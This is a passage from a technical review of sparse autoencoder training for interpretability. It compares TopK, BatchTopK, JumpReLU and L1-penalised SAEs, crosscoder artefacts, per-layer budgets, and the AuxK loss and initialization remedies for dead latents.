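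At the same width and a similar L0, TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU and slightly lower precision, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value. Gao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU latent is often weakly active on text unrelated to its main pattern, and TopK sets most of these weak activations to zero.

I expect some of this gain comes from the scoring alone, because it counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Removing weak activations raises recall even if the strong ones are no easier to explain. The method can also find only token patterns, so it is of little use for a latent that responds to an abstract topic.

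### False differences between two models

L1 penalties can cause a more serious mistake in crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly on two models to find out what fine-tuning changed. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for the original (base) model and one for the fine-tuned (chat) model. If the base direction has almost no length, researchers usually conclude that chat training introduced the concept.

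Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong under L1. The penalty on an input is

$$\sum_j z_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of latent j. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The penalty also allows a shared concept to split in two. A shared latent with activation 1 and two directions of length 1 costs 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, also cost 1 + 1 = 2 and give the same reconstruction. The penalty is indifferent between the two arrangements, although L0 is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. BatchTopK has a reason to prefer the first, because the second uses up two places in its budget.

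Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. To check the supposedly chat-only latents, they found the multiple of each latent's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They counted a latent as falsely chat-only if its ratio was above 0.6. They repeated the comparison on four other model pairs, including one with a model fine-tuned on medical text and one with a model trained further on reasoning.

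| Fine-tuned model | L1: latents found | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents found | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

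The last two rows are weak evidence for BatchTopK, since a method that finds nothing produces no false positives. However, the Gemma chat result doesn't depend on BatchTopK being more selective. Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model, to match the number from L1. Of these, 301 had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 latents.

The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models. When Minder and colleagues used all the latents to turn base activations into approximate chat activations, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap in next-token predictions over full responses, and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. The L1 crosscoder also contained useful chat latents, but the lengths of its directions identified them poorly. Ranking its latents by the ratio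 test instead worked almost as well as using the BatchTopK crosscoder.

Part of the problem is specific to crosscoders, because their penalty adds the lengths of a latent's chat and base directions. Suppose these lengths are 1 and 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the penalty from 1.1 to 1, or 9%. In an ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end, the penalty would be proportional to the combined length, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, so removing the base direction would lower it by only 0.5%. The study covers only middle layers of fairly small models. Since it has no TopK crosscoder, its results can't separate the effect of dropping L1 from that of setting the number of active latents per batch instead of per input.

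### What a comparison at equal L0 can show

Comparing SAEs at the same width and L0 shows which training method preserves more information with a given number of active latents. Without that control, an SAE could look better just because it used more latents. Even when the average L0 is equal, TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, while ReLU and gated SAEs can use 20 on one token and 200 on another.

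Lower error at equal L0 also doesn't mean that an SAE has found more of the true features. In the July 2026 audit, the TopK SAE with k = 9 had about a ninth of the error of the L1 SAE with an L0 of 7.9, yet it recovered slightly fewer features. At k = 4 the recovery score was perfect, but for 2 of the 22 features the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. In both cases the synthetic model had placed two features on the same line with opposite signs. The SAE had one latent for the line, and its direction matched both features, but it could only be active for the positive one.

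*Beyond the Hard Budget* adds an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs trained on vision models. The penalty applies only to positive pre-activations that TopK has discarded, and only for latents selected elsewhere in the batch, so it does not directly shrink the selected activations. For an SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 32 on one image model, adding the penalty barely changed the share of variance explained, from 0.776 to 0.780. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, rose from 0.346 to 0.474. The gains were much smaller on some other models, but they occurred in every setting tested, so TopK and an L1 penalty can be used together.

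These comparisons also leave out reproducibility, where L1 has an advantage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs trained with L1 shared a larger fraction of their latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even after controlling for sparsity.

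The variation between seeds is a reason not to treat the latents of one TopK SAE as a complete list of the model's features. Some latents that appeared with only one seed were easy to interpret, so a single training run probably misses meaningful features. The greater consistency of the L1 latents doesn't mean they are more accurate, because a biased method can make the same mistake every time.

### What remains to be tuned

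Without λ, researchers don't have to search for the coefficient that gives the desired L0. They only have to tune the learning rate and the settings that both methods share. They still have to train five SAEs to get results at five values of L0, but they can choose those values in advance.

TopK does not make it easier to choose how many latents should be active. Reconstruction error can't identify the right k, because a larger k normally gives a lower error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the wrong L0 leads an SAE to learn the wrong latents. Paulo and Belrose found that raising either k or the width reduced the overlap between the latents learned from different seeds, while longer training increased it.

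Gao and colleagues found that the largest usable learning rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE with four times as many latents needs half the learning rate. The number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-2 small grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$, so an SAE four times as wide needs about 2.3 times as many tokens. They swept learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to the large ones, which took much less compute than a full search at every width.

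AuxK adds three settings: the cut-off for calling a latent dead, the number of dead latents it uses (typically the 512 with the highest scores) and its weight α (typically 1/32). Gao and colleagues report that training is not very sensitive to the last two. Other details mattered more at scale. The GPT-4 runs needed gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, to remain stable at higher learning rates. The optimiser, Adam, also needed an unusually small value for one of its constants, because averaging over large batches makes the gradients tiny.

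Minder and colleagues also had to tune their BatchTopK crosscoders. The initial length of the decoder directions was crucial for convergence, and the best value was 1.0 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the Llama model, they also started with k at 1,000 and lowered it to 200 over 5,000 steps to prevent dead latents, much as Makhzani and Frey had done with their small image models. They tuned their L1 crosscoder as well, raising its coefficient slightly in the second epoch because too many latents were active.

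Penalty-based SAEs can also be trained to a chosen L0. The loss that Yin and colleagues used estimates the number of active latents with a smooth function and penalises its relative distance from a target. The resulting L0 is usually close to the target but not exact, so they adjusted the target and retrained up to three times. Most of their SAEs ended within 1% of the intended L0. TopK does not need these extra runs because it sets L0 directly.

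## Training comparisons of BatchTopK with TopK, JumpReLU and other budget rules

We need to compare trained SAEs that differ only in their selection rule to measure how much of BatchTopK's advantage in the two-token example carries over to a real model.

### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues reported a first sweep on GPT-2 small in July 2024 and warned that the result might be a fluke of their set-up. Their December paper added Gemma 2 2B and a comparison with JumpReLU. They trained the SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma, using web text cut into sequences of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE saw a billion tokens in batches of 4,096, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents. The paper gives the Gemma dictionary width as 12,288 in the main text but 16,384 in the appendix.

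On GPT-2 small with k = 32, BatchTopK had a lower normalised MSE than TopK and raised the downstream loss less at nearly every width. It also beat TopK on both models across the values of k at a fixed width. The comparison is well controlled because the two kinds of SAE had the same loss, auxiliary term, optimiser settings and average L0. The main weakness is that all the SAEs used a single learning rate. Bussmann and colleagues also give no results for repeated runs with other random seeds.

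The comparison with JumpReLU is harder to judge. Bussmann and colleagues had to search for penalty coefficients to bring JumpReLU's L0 close to 16, 32 and 64, and settled on 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 small and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma. They don't state the L0 that each coefficient produced, although they criticise an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU for comparing SAEs whose L0 differed noticeably. They also trained the JumpReLU SAEs without an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

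With those reservations, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both reconstruction error and downstream loss on GPT-2 small, at every level of sparsity. On Gemma, the larger model, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every k, but its downstream loss was better only at k = 16 and was worse at k = 32 and 64.

Neither method trains on the downstream loss, and the experiment doesn't explain the split. One possible explanation is that JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK compares all latents on one scale. Ayonrinde points out that latents may have different natural scales, and that a weak activation can still be critical in some contexts. A latent with a low threshold could keep such activations under JumpReLU, but under BatchTopK they have to outrank strong activations of unrelated latents. If this fully explained the split, though, we would expect some sign of it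 on GPT-2 small too.

Bussmann and colleagues did not measure interpretability. They expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the architectures are similar. That is reasonable, but the selection rule determines which latents receive gradients, so similar architectures can still learn different dictionaries.

### How the tokens divide the budget

Bussmann and colleagues counted the active latents on each token to check that their SAEs used different numbers of latents for different tokens. The counts ranged from one to more than 80, with a separate peak at the low end.

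They attribute the peak to the beginning-of-sequence token, which opens every text. This token makes up close to 1 in 128 tokens when sequences are 128 tokens long, which is consistent with the peak. Nothing precedes it, so its activation vector is always the same. One latent could in principle reconstruct that vector, but a TopK SAE with k = 32 still uses 32.

However, this token frees few latents for the others. If BatchTopK uses one latent on the marker instead of 32, it has 31 to distribute over the other 127 tokens. That gives each of them about 0.24 extra latents, or 0.8% of its budget. Any benefit from flexible allocation must therefore come mostly from differences among ordinary tokens.

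Ayonrinde found the same two-peaked distribution on layer 6 of GPT-2 small with Mutual Choice, which is nearly identical to BatchTopK. The marker used about 10 latents, while an ideal allocation would use one, so the shared cut-off wasted some latents even on the easiest token.

Images show a comparable pattern. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to remove unwanted concepts from its output. The parts of the model they studied represent an image as a 16 × 16 grid of activation vectors, one per patch. At k = 32, the average is 256 × 32 = 8,192 active latents per image, but a notable number of images had far fewer or far more. Patches near the centre had more active latents than the background, which Cywiński and Deja connect to the kind of pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. The corners also had many, which fits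 less well with the idea that more detailed patches get more active latents. The study included no TopK SAE for comparison, so it shows how BatchTopK distributes active latents but not whether the images benefit.

Variation in the counts may not reflect how many concepts each token contains. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) calls the variation "largely incidental". Several high activations on one token may mean that it contains several concepts, but they may also come from redundant latents or noise. In the crosstalk example, a latent scored 2.4 for a direction the input did not contain. Under BatchTopK, that score would count towards giving the token another latent.

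Their alternative is to learn the number of latents for each input. A small network reads the activation vector x and outputs

$$\hat{k} = k_{max}\,\sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x))$$

where σ squeezes the network's output to between 0 and 1, and $k_{max}$ is an upper limit. The SAE then keeps the $\hat{k}$ largest activations, rounded to a whole number. Rounding and ranking block the gradient, so for most of training a soft version of TopK multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $\hat{k}$. This created a loophole, because the SAE could hide information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights. To close it, Stępień and colleagues freeze the small network late in training and switch to the hard rule.

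The choice for a token no longer depends on the rest of the batch, but a penalty is needed to keep the average $\hat{k}$ near the target. This brings back a coefficient like the one TopK removed.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, tie k to a rating of the text instead. They had GPT-4.1-mini score passages for complexity from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the language model's activations. A higher predicted score gives a larger k, which ranged from 103 to 394 on samples from Pythia-160M. Yao and colleagues report better reconstruction than fixed-sparsity SAEs on ten language models. But a passage that reads as complex need not have many features at each token, so the rating is at best an indirect guide to how many latents a vector needs.

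### The activation lottery

*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* accepts that tokens should share a budget but objects to how BatchTopK allocates it. The paper describes an "activation lottery", in which rare but very large activations are selected over frequent, moderate ones.

Keeping the large activations is generally the right choice for reconstruction. The objection matters if a researcher wants latents that identify known concepts, because a moderate activation may do that better than a very large one.

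The proposed remedy, Sampled-SAE, is a variant of BatchTopK that selects active latents only from the ℓ × k latents with the highest scores over the batch, where the researcher chooses ℓ.

The experiments used layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents, k = 60 and 25 million tokens, a fortieth as many as Bussmann and colleagues used. At ℓ = 5, a batch of 4,096 tokens has only 300 candidate latents, less than 0.5% of the dictionary. The table compares ordinary BatchTopK with three ways of scoring latents. The L2 norm is the square root of a latent's summed squared pre-activations, entropy measures how evenly those pre-activations are spread over the tokens, and the random pool is chosen without using them. The accuracies come from sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a known concept, such as positive sentiment, from a few latents.

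| | BatchTopK | L2 norm, ℓ = 5 | Entropy, ℓ = 3 | Random, ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised MSE | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.308 | 0.138 |
| Accuracy with 1 latent | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.682 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy with 2 latents | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.728 | 0.721 |
| Accuracy with 5 latents | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.787 | 0.780 |
| Accuracy with 10 latents | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.829 |

The L2-norm pool was clearly better than BatchTopK with one latent and with five, about the same with two, and worse with ten. It also nearly doubled the reconstruction error. The comparison slightly favours Sampled-SAE because the table shows the most accurate pool size for each scoring rule, while BatchTopK had no pool size to choose.

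Sampled-SAE's L2-norm pools substantially reduced feature absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. For example, an SAE might learn a latent for "dog" and another for "animal, except dogs", so that each dog activates one latent instead of two. The pools did not make the latents easier to describe. In a test where a language model writes a description of a latent and a judge uses it to predict where the latent is active, BatchTopK scored 0.887 and the L2-norm pool, this time with ℓ = 100, scored 0.868. BatchTopK was also more reproducible. The average best match between latents from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.277, compared with 0.179 for the L2-norm pool.

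There are two reasons to doubt that these gains come from fixing the lottery. The L2 norm doesn't penalise rare spikes. The paper gives the example of one latent active at strength 10 on half of the tokens and another at strength 100 on 5% of them, and expects the steadier latent to score higher. Over 100 tokens, the summed squares are 50 × 10² = 5,000 for the steady latent and 5 × 100² = 50,000 for the spiky one, so the spiky one ranks first. Entropy, as the paper defines it, does favour latents that are evenly active, and the entropy pool was worse than BatchTopK in three of the four probing tests. (It was also smaller, at 180 candidates, so the scoring rule may not be solely to blame.)

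The other reason is that a small candidate pool forces its latents to be active often. The paper reports that the L2-norm pools produced two to three times as many latents active on more than 10% of tokens, and concludes that BatchTopK underuses such latents. But if 300 candidates must supply 60 active latents per token, the average candidate is active on 20% of the tokens in the batch. Any ℓ below 10 puts this average above 10%, regardless of the data.

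A synthetic test with 1,024 known features of varying frequency and strength could have settled the matter, but the Sampled-SAEs trained so poorly that the planned comparison of recovered features did not go ahead. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance in the same test. So far, on one layer of one small model, a small candidate pool seems to worsen reconstruction but reduce absorption and sometimes improve probing.

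### Giving each latent a quota

The rules proposed since TopK differ mainly in which count they fix and which they leave free.

| Rule | Fixed in advance | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Latents per token | Tokens per latent |
| BatchTopK, Mutual Choice | Activations per batch | Latents per token, tokens per latent |
| Sampled-SAE | Activations per batch, size of the candidate pool | Latents per token, tokens per candidate |
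| Feature Choice | Tokens per latent | Latents per token |
| Cross-Layer TopK | Latents per token, summed over layers | Latents per layer |

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token. Feature Choice, which Ayonrinde proposed together with Mutual Choice, instead keeps the m largest pre-activations for each latent across tokens.

In the two-token example, token 1 has pre-activations of 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5, and token 2 has 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. With m = 1, each latent is active only on the token where its pre-activation is larger. That is token 1 for all four latents, so token 2 has no active latents. The total squared error is 4 + 1 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 5.17, which is lower than TopK's 9.42 but higher than BatchTopK's 1.42. Because the fourth latent must be active on one token, the rule keeps its 0.5 on token 1 and discards the first latent's 2.0 on token 2.

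Equal quotas also suit real data badly, because some concepts are far more common than others. In the SAEs that Gao and colleagues released, Ayonrinde found that a latent's frequency falls with its rank roughly as word frequency does in English. Feature Choice therefore sets the quota of the latent with rank i in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

with α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 6.8 for GPT-2 small. For a dictionary of 6,144 latents with 0.8% active and Ayonrinde's batches of 1,536 tokens, this works out at 1,436 tokens for the most common latent, 104 for the hundredth and a single token for the rarest. Equal quotas recovered over 10% less of the model's loss.

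Ayonrinde trained SAEs with Mutual Choice first and finished with Feature Choice. These SAEs had a better downstream loss than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and none of their latents were dead, even at widths of 16 and 34 million. Ayonrinde compares this with 7% dead latents for a TopK SAE with 16 million latents and 64.7% for a penalty-based SAE with 34 million. The comparison is not controlled, because other groups trained those two SAEs, on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. At about 6,000 latents, TopK SAEs had no dead latents either.

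The rule also nearly guarantees that there are no dead latents, because a latent with a quota of one token per batch is active in every batch where any of its pre-activations is positive. If its concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, about 98% of 1,536-token batches won't contain it, and in those the latent has to be active on something else. Ayonrinde recommends batches large enough that each latent's concept appears every few batches, which becomes computationally demanding for the rarest concepts.

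### Adding a penalty to a fixed budget

The number of active latents (L0) is a crude measure of how much of the code a token uses. The activations 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an L0 of 4, and so do 5, 1, 1 and 1, but in the second list one latent accounts for more than half of the total activation. Tokens can therefore differ in how much of the code they use even when k is fixed.

Besides its L1 penalty on discarded activations, *Beyond the Hard Budget* tests a second penalty, which acts on the positive pre-activations before TopK makes its selection. It penalises the ratio

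$$\frac{\|a\|_1}{\|a\|_2}$$

where a is the list of positive pre-activations, $\|a\|_1$ is their sum and $\|a\|_2$ is the square root of their summed squares. The square of the ratio approximates the number of latents doing real work. It is 16/4 = 4 for the four equal activations and 64/28 ≈ 2.3 for the uneven ones. Doubling all the activations leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty does not cause shrinkage of the whole code in the way that L1 does.

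Like the L1 penalty, this one skips latents that TopK doesn't select anywhere in the batch. Otherwise it would push down latents that get no opposing gradient from the reconstruction. In one setting, applying the L1 penalty to all latents raised the number of dead latents from 12 to 2,426 out of 8,192.

The next table gives results for three image models on the Open Images dataset, with k = 64, averaged over three seeds. CLIP and SigLIP2 were trained on images paired with text, and the ViT was trained on labelled images. Each cell lists the results for plain TopK, TopK with the L1 penalty, and TopK with the ratio penalty, in that order.

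| Image model | Share of variance explained | Monosemanticity | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.758 / 0.759 / 0.767 | 0.386 / 0.424 / 0.401 | 2 / 1 / 10 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.752 / 0.753 / 0.759 | 0.519 / 0.545 / 0.522 | 140 / 83 / 254 |
| ViT | 0.704 / 0.706 / 0.720 | 0.129 / 0.217 / 0.195 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

The L1 penalty improves monosemanticity more than the ratio penalty does. The ratio penalty slightly improved reconstruction in all 18 combinations of image model, dataset and k, but it tends to leave more latents dead.

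The monosemanticity score measures image similarity using the same model whose activations the SAE decomposes, so a check against human labels is useful. One such check takes the images that activate a latent and measures the share that belong to their most common class. On ImageNet with the ViT and k = 32, this share was 0.244 for plain TopK, 0.384 with the L1 penalty and 0.310 with the ratio penalty, so the improvement is not just an artefact of the score.

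These gains require tuning a coefficient again. For every combination, the penalty's coefficient was chosen to maximise monosemanticity on held-out images without making reconstruction worse. The experiments cover only TopK, and the paper leaves BatchTopK to future work. It isn't clear that the penalty would also help BatchTopK, because shrinking discarded activations changes the values that BatchTopK compares across tokens.

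### One budget for all layers

BatchTopK shares a budget across tokens, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to layers. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate part of a model's computation. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block, which transforms every token's vector separately. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. In the cross-layer version, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and every later one.

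The direct extension of TopK gives each layer k latents per token. Cross-Layer TopK instead puts the latents of all L layers into one list for each token and keeps the L × k with the highest scores. A latent's score is its activation multiplied by the overall length of its decoder directions, because these lengths are not fixed, so the activation alone does not measure the latent's contribution. Each token still has exactly L × k active latents, so the selection does not depend on the rest of the batch and the rule works unchanged after training.

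Zhuo and colleagues trained transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active latents per token. On held-out text, pooling the layers lowered the normalised MSE from 27.64% to 27.07%. They found that the error falls in proportion to $k^{-0.13}$ as the budget $k$ grows, so pooling reduces the error about as much as using 17% more active latents would.

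Separate budgets would have given every layer 10 latents. The shared budget gave layer 16 an average of 14.4 and layer 36 only 0.9. Between layers 5 and 27, the allocation had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer had been to reconstruct with a fixed budget. The hardest layers, 15 to 19, improved by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The last nine layers all got worse, by up to 2.2 points, so someone who mainly studies late layers may prefer separate budgets.

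The transcoders with better reconstruction were also better for tracing how the model reaches a prediction. On 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues measured the share of influence on the predicted token that runs from the input words entirely through latents, without passing through the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct. This share was 0.617 with the pooled budget and 0.577 with separate budgets.

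JumpReLU reconstructed much worse, with an error of 32.17% despite using 452 latents per token. Its penalty weakened as L0 approached the target of 360, so training stalled above the target, and 41.2% of its latents were dead. Zhuo and colleagues note that its coefficient needs repeated tuning to prevent this. I read this as evidence that JumpReLU is hard to train at this scale, not as a measure of how accurately a well-tuned version would reconstruct.

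### Checks by other groups

The results for candidate pools, Feature Choice, the two penalties and pooling across layers come from the groups that proposed them. BatchTopK's advantage over TopK has some independent support.

The closest check is an independent one by Ayonrinde, in which Mutual Choice SAEs had a better downstream loss than TopK SAEs at equal sparsity on GPT-2 small. Ayonrinde used a different layer from Bussmann and colleagues and a much shorter training run of roughly 15 million tokens. Mutual Choice also had an auxiliary loss for latents that were rarely active but not yet dead, so some of its advantage may come from that loss instead of the shared budget.

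Results from Zhuo and colleagues are less favourable. They also trained a version that shares one budget across all layers and all tokens in a batch. Its error was 26.98% during training, compared with 27.07% for Cross-Layer TopK on held-out text. If the two figures are comparable, sharing the budget across tokens helped only about as much as adding 3% more active latents, far less than sharing it across layers did. However, they discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which were the first token of a text, and this removed one source of benefit from sharing across tokens.

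The small advantage also disappeared when thresholds replaced the batch rule. The error on held-out text rose to 29.04%, and the average number of active latents fell to 289. Zhuo and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each latent, whereas Bussmann and colleagues use a single threshold for all latents, so ordinary BatchTopK SAEs would not necessarily lose the advantage.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Bussmann and colleagues had used, also on a billion tokens. The two behaved similarly at low L0, while JumpReLU was better at sparse probing at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not repeat the reconstruction test, but their result agrees in direction with the downstream losses on Gemma, where BatchTopK was ahead only at the smallest k.

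## Ablation experiments on dead latents and the auxiliary loss

Leaving out AuxK, as Bussmann and colleagues did for their JumpReLU SAEs, can leave many latents dead. When Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 2 million latents and no measures to keep them alive, up to 90% of the latents died. At that rate, only about 200,000 latents work, but training still requires computation for all 2 million.

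### Why a dead latent stays dead

The main loss updates only selected latents, so a latent that is never selected keeps the same encoder row and decoder direction, even if that direction would be useful. It can become active again by chance, for example if the shared vector $b_{pre}$ shifts or the scores of other latents fall, but the main loss does not optimise for this.

Dead latents also occur without hard selection. In a ReLU SAE, a latent gets no gradient on inputs where its pre-activation is negative, so it stays dead if that happens on every input. An early remedy was resampling, which gives dead latents new weights at a few points during training. AuxK instead gives them a gradient at every step. Gao and colleagues describe it as similar to "ghost grads", an earlier method from Anthropic.

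### AuxK step by step

For each batch, AuxK works as follows:

1. Flag every latent that has not been active for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. With the batches of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues used in most runs, this is about 76 training steps.
2. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$ for each token.
3. Among the flagged latents, keep the $k_{aux}$ with the largest pre-activations on that token and set the others to zero.
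4. Multiply the kept activations by their decoder directions and add them up. The result, $\hat{e}$, is the dead latents' reconstruction of the residual.
5. Add the squared error of this reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The auxiliary loss usually has a weight of α = 1/32. Gao and colleagues set $k_{aux}$ to a power of two near half the length of the activation vector. This gives 512 for GPT-2 small, 16 times as many latents per token as the main reconstruction uses at k = 32. If 1.9 million latents are dead, a batch of 131,072 tokens allows about 67 million auxiliary activations, or about 36 per dead latent on average. These may be very unevenly spread, because only the highest-ranked dead latents are selected for each token.

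Suppose the residual on a token is (0.6, 0.2), and one dead latent has decoder direction (1, 0) and activation 0.1. Its reconstruction of the residual is (0.1, 0), which leaves (0.5, 0.2). The auxiliary loss before weighting is therefore

$$0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$$

The gradient with respect to the activation is −2 × 0.5 = −1, so gradient descent raises the activation. The best activation for this direction is 0.6, which leaves a loss of 0.04 because (1, 0) can't reproduce the second component. Gradient descent also turns the decoder direction towards the remaining error. If the decoder direction reached (0.95, 0.32), the direction of the residual, an activation of 0.63 would remove the error.

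AuxK raises a dead latent's score on inputs where the latent could help, but the latent enters the main reconstruction $\hat{x}$ only if its score passes the cut-off. Once the main rule selects the latent, its dead flag is cleared and the main loss trains it instead.

### Holding the residual fixed

The residual depends on the active latents, so training could also lower the AuxK loss by changing them. In the example, the AuxK loss would be zero if the active latents left an error of (0.1, 0), because the dead latent already reconstructs that error, whereas the main loss is lowest when they leave no error.

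Common implementations avoid this conflict by treating $e$ as a constant when computing gradients. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations with known features, does this to keep the auxiliary loss from affecting the main reconstruction. Without this, the distortion would be small at the usual weight. If the active latents could produce any error, the combined loss would be lowest at $e = \hat{e}/33$, or about (0.003, 0). With α = 1, it would be lowest at $e = (0.05, 0)$, half of what the dead latent reconstructs.

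### Cost and settings

AuxK adds about 10% to the computation. Scoring every latent takes the most computation, and the SAE has already done this to rank them. AuxK reuses the scores and adds a second ranking and a sparse decoding step.

Gao and colleagues rescale the auxiliary loss separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training. In large runs, the auxiliary loss very occasionally became an invalid number, so they set it to zero when that happened to keep the run from collapsing.

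The low sensitivity to α probably has something to do with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. After a latent has been dead for a while, its gradients come almost entirely from AuxK, so halving α halves both the gradient and its typical size and leaves the update nearly unchanged.

### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

The other main remedy is to change how the weights are initialized. Gao and colleagues give each latent a random decoder direction and point its encoder row in the same direction, so the encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix, up to scale. The two matrices can then diverge during training.

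A two-dimensional example suggests why this helps. Let $x - b_{pre}$ be (1, 0), and suppose a latent is active on it at 0.5. If the latent's decoder direction is (1, 0), it lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.25, and the gradient raises its score on similar inputs. If its decoder direction is (0, 1), it raises the squared error to 1.25, and the gradient lowers its score. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if the encoder and decoder start with independent weights, most latents resemble the second case. Early training would then lower many latents' scores on the inputs that activate them.

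In a separate test on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 latents and k = 32, the transposed start also substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues also tried scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had about the same length as the inputs. This made no difference with the transposed start and was slightly harmful without it.

### What the ablations found

The main ablation used GPT-2 small, about 2 million latents and k = 32. With AuxK, the transposed initialization or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first, then generally fell for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to using both together.

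In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, 7% of the latents (more than a million) were dead despite both remedies. They ran out of compute before this SAE converged, so a longer run might have revived more of them. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that lowering the learning rate reduced the number of dead latents.

A study of medical search gives a cleaner estimate of what AuxK adds to the transposed start. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole documents or queries. Their SAEs all began with matching encoder and decoder weights. On embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-001 model, with 9,216 latents, they counted the following numbers of dead latents, averaged over three seeds:

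| k | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29.4%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14.1%) | 184 (2.0%) |
| 256 | 374 (4.1%) | not tested |

Transposed initialization alone was therefore not enough to prevent dead latents on these data, and AuxK revived nearly all of those that remained. An estimated 38 latents stayed dead, with a 95% confidence interval of ±116, which is small compared with the drop of nearly 2,700.

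The need for AuxK also depends on the data and the width. Without AuxK, autoencoders with 3,072 latents trained on embeddings from another model, BGE, had only 5.4% dead latents at k = 64 and about 1% at k = 128 and 256.

### Does TopK itself leave fewer latents dead?

TopK SAEs have a reputation for few dead latents. One argument for this is that they don't need an L1 penalty, which pushes down every active latent and could drive weak ones to zero permanently. But TopK also makes it harder for a latent to activate, because its pre-activation must be among the k largest as well as positive.

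In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty-based baselines ended with about as many dead latents as the TopK SAEs or fewer, so the results don't support the view that TopK SAEs have fewer dead latents. The baselines also had remedies for dead latents: resampling on GPT-2 small and, on GPT-4, an L1 coefficient that rose gradually over the first 5% of training.

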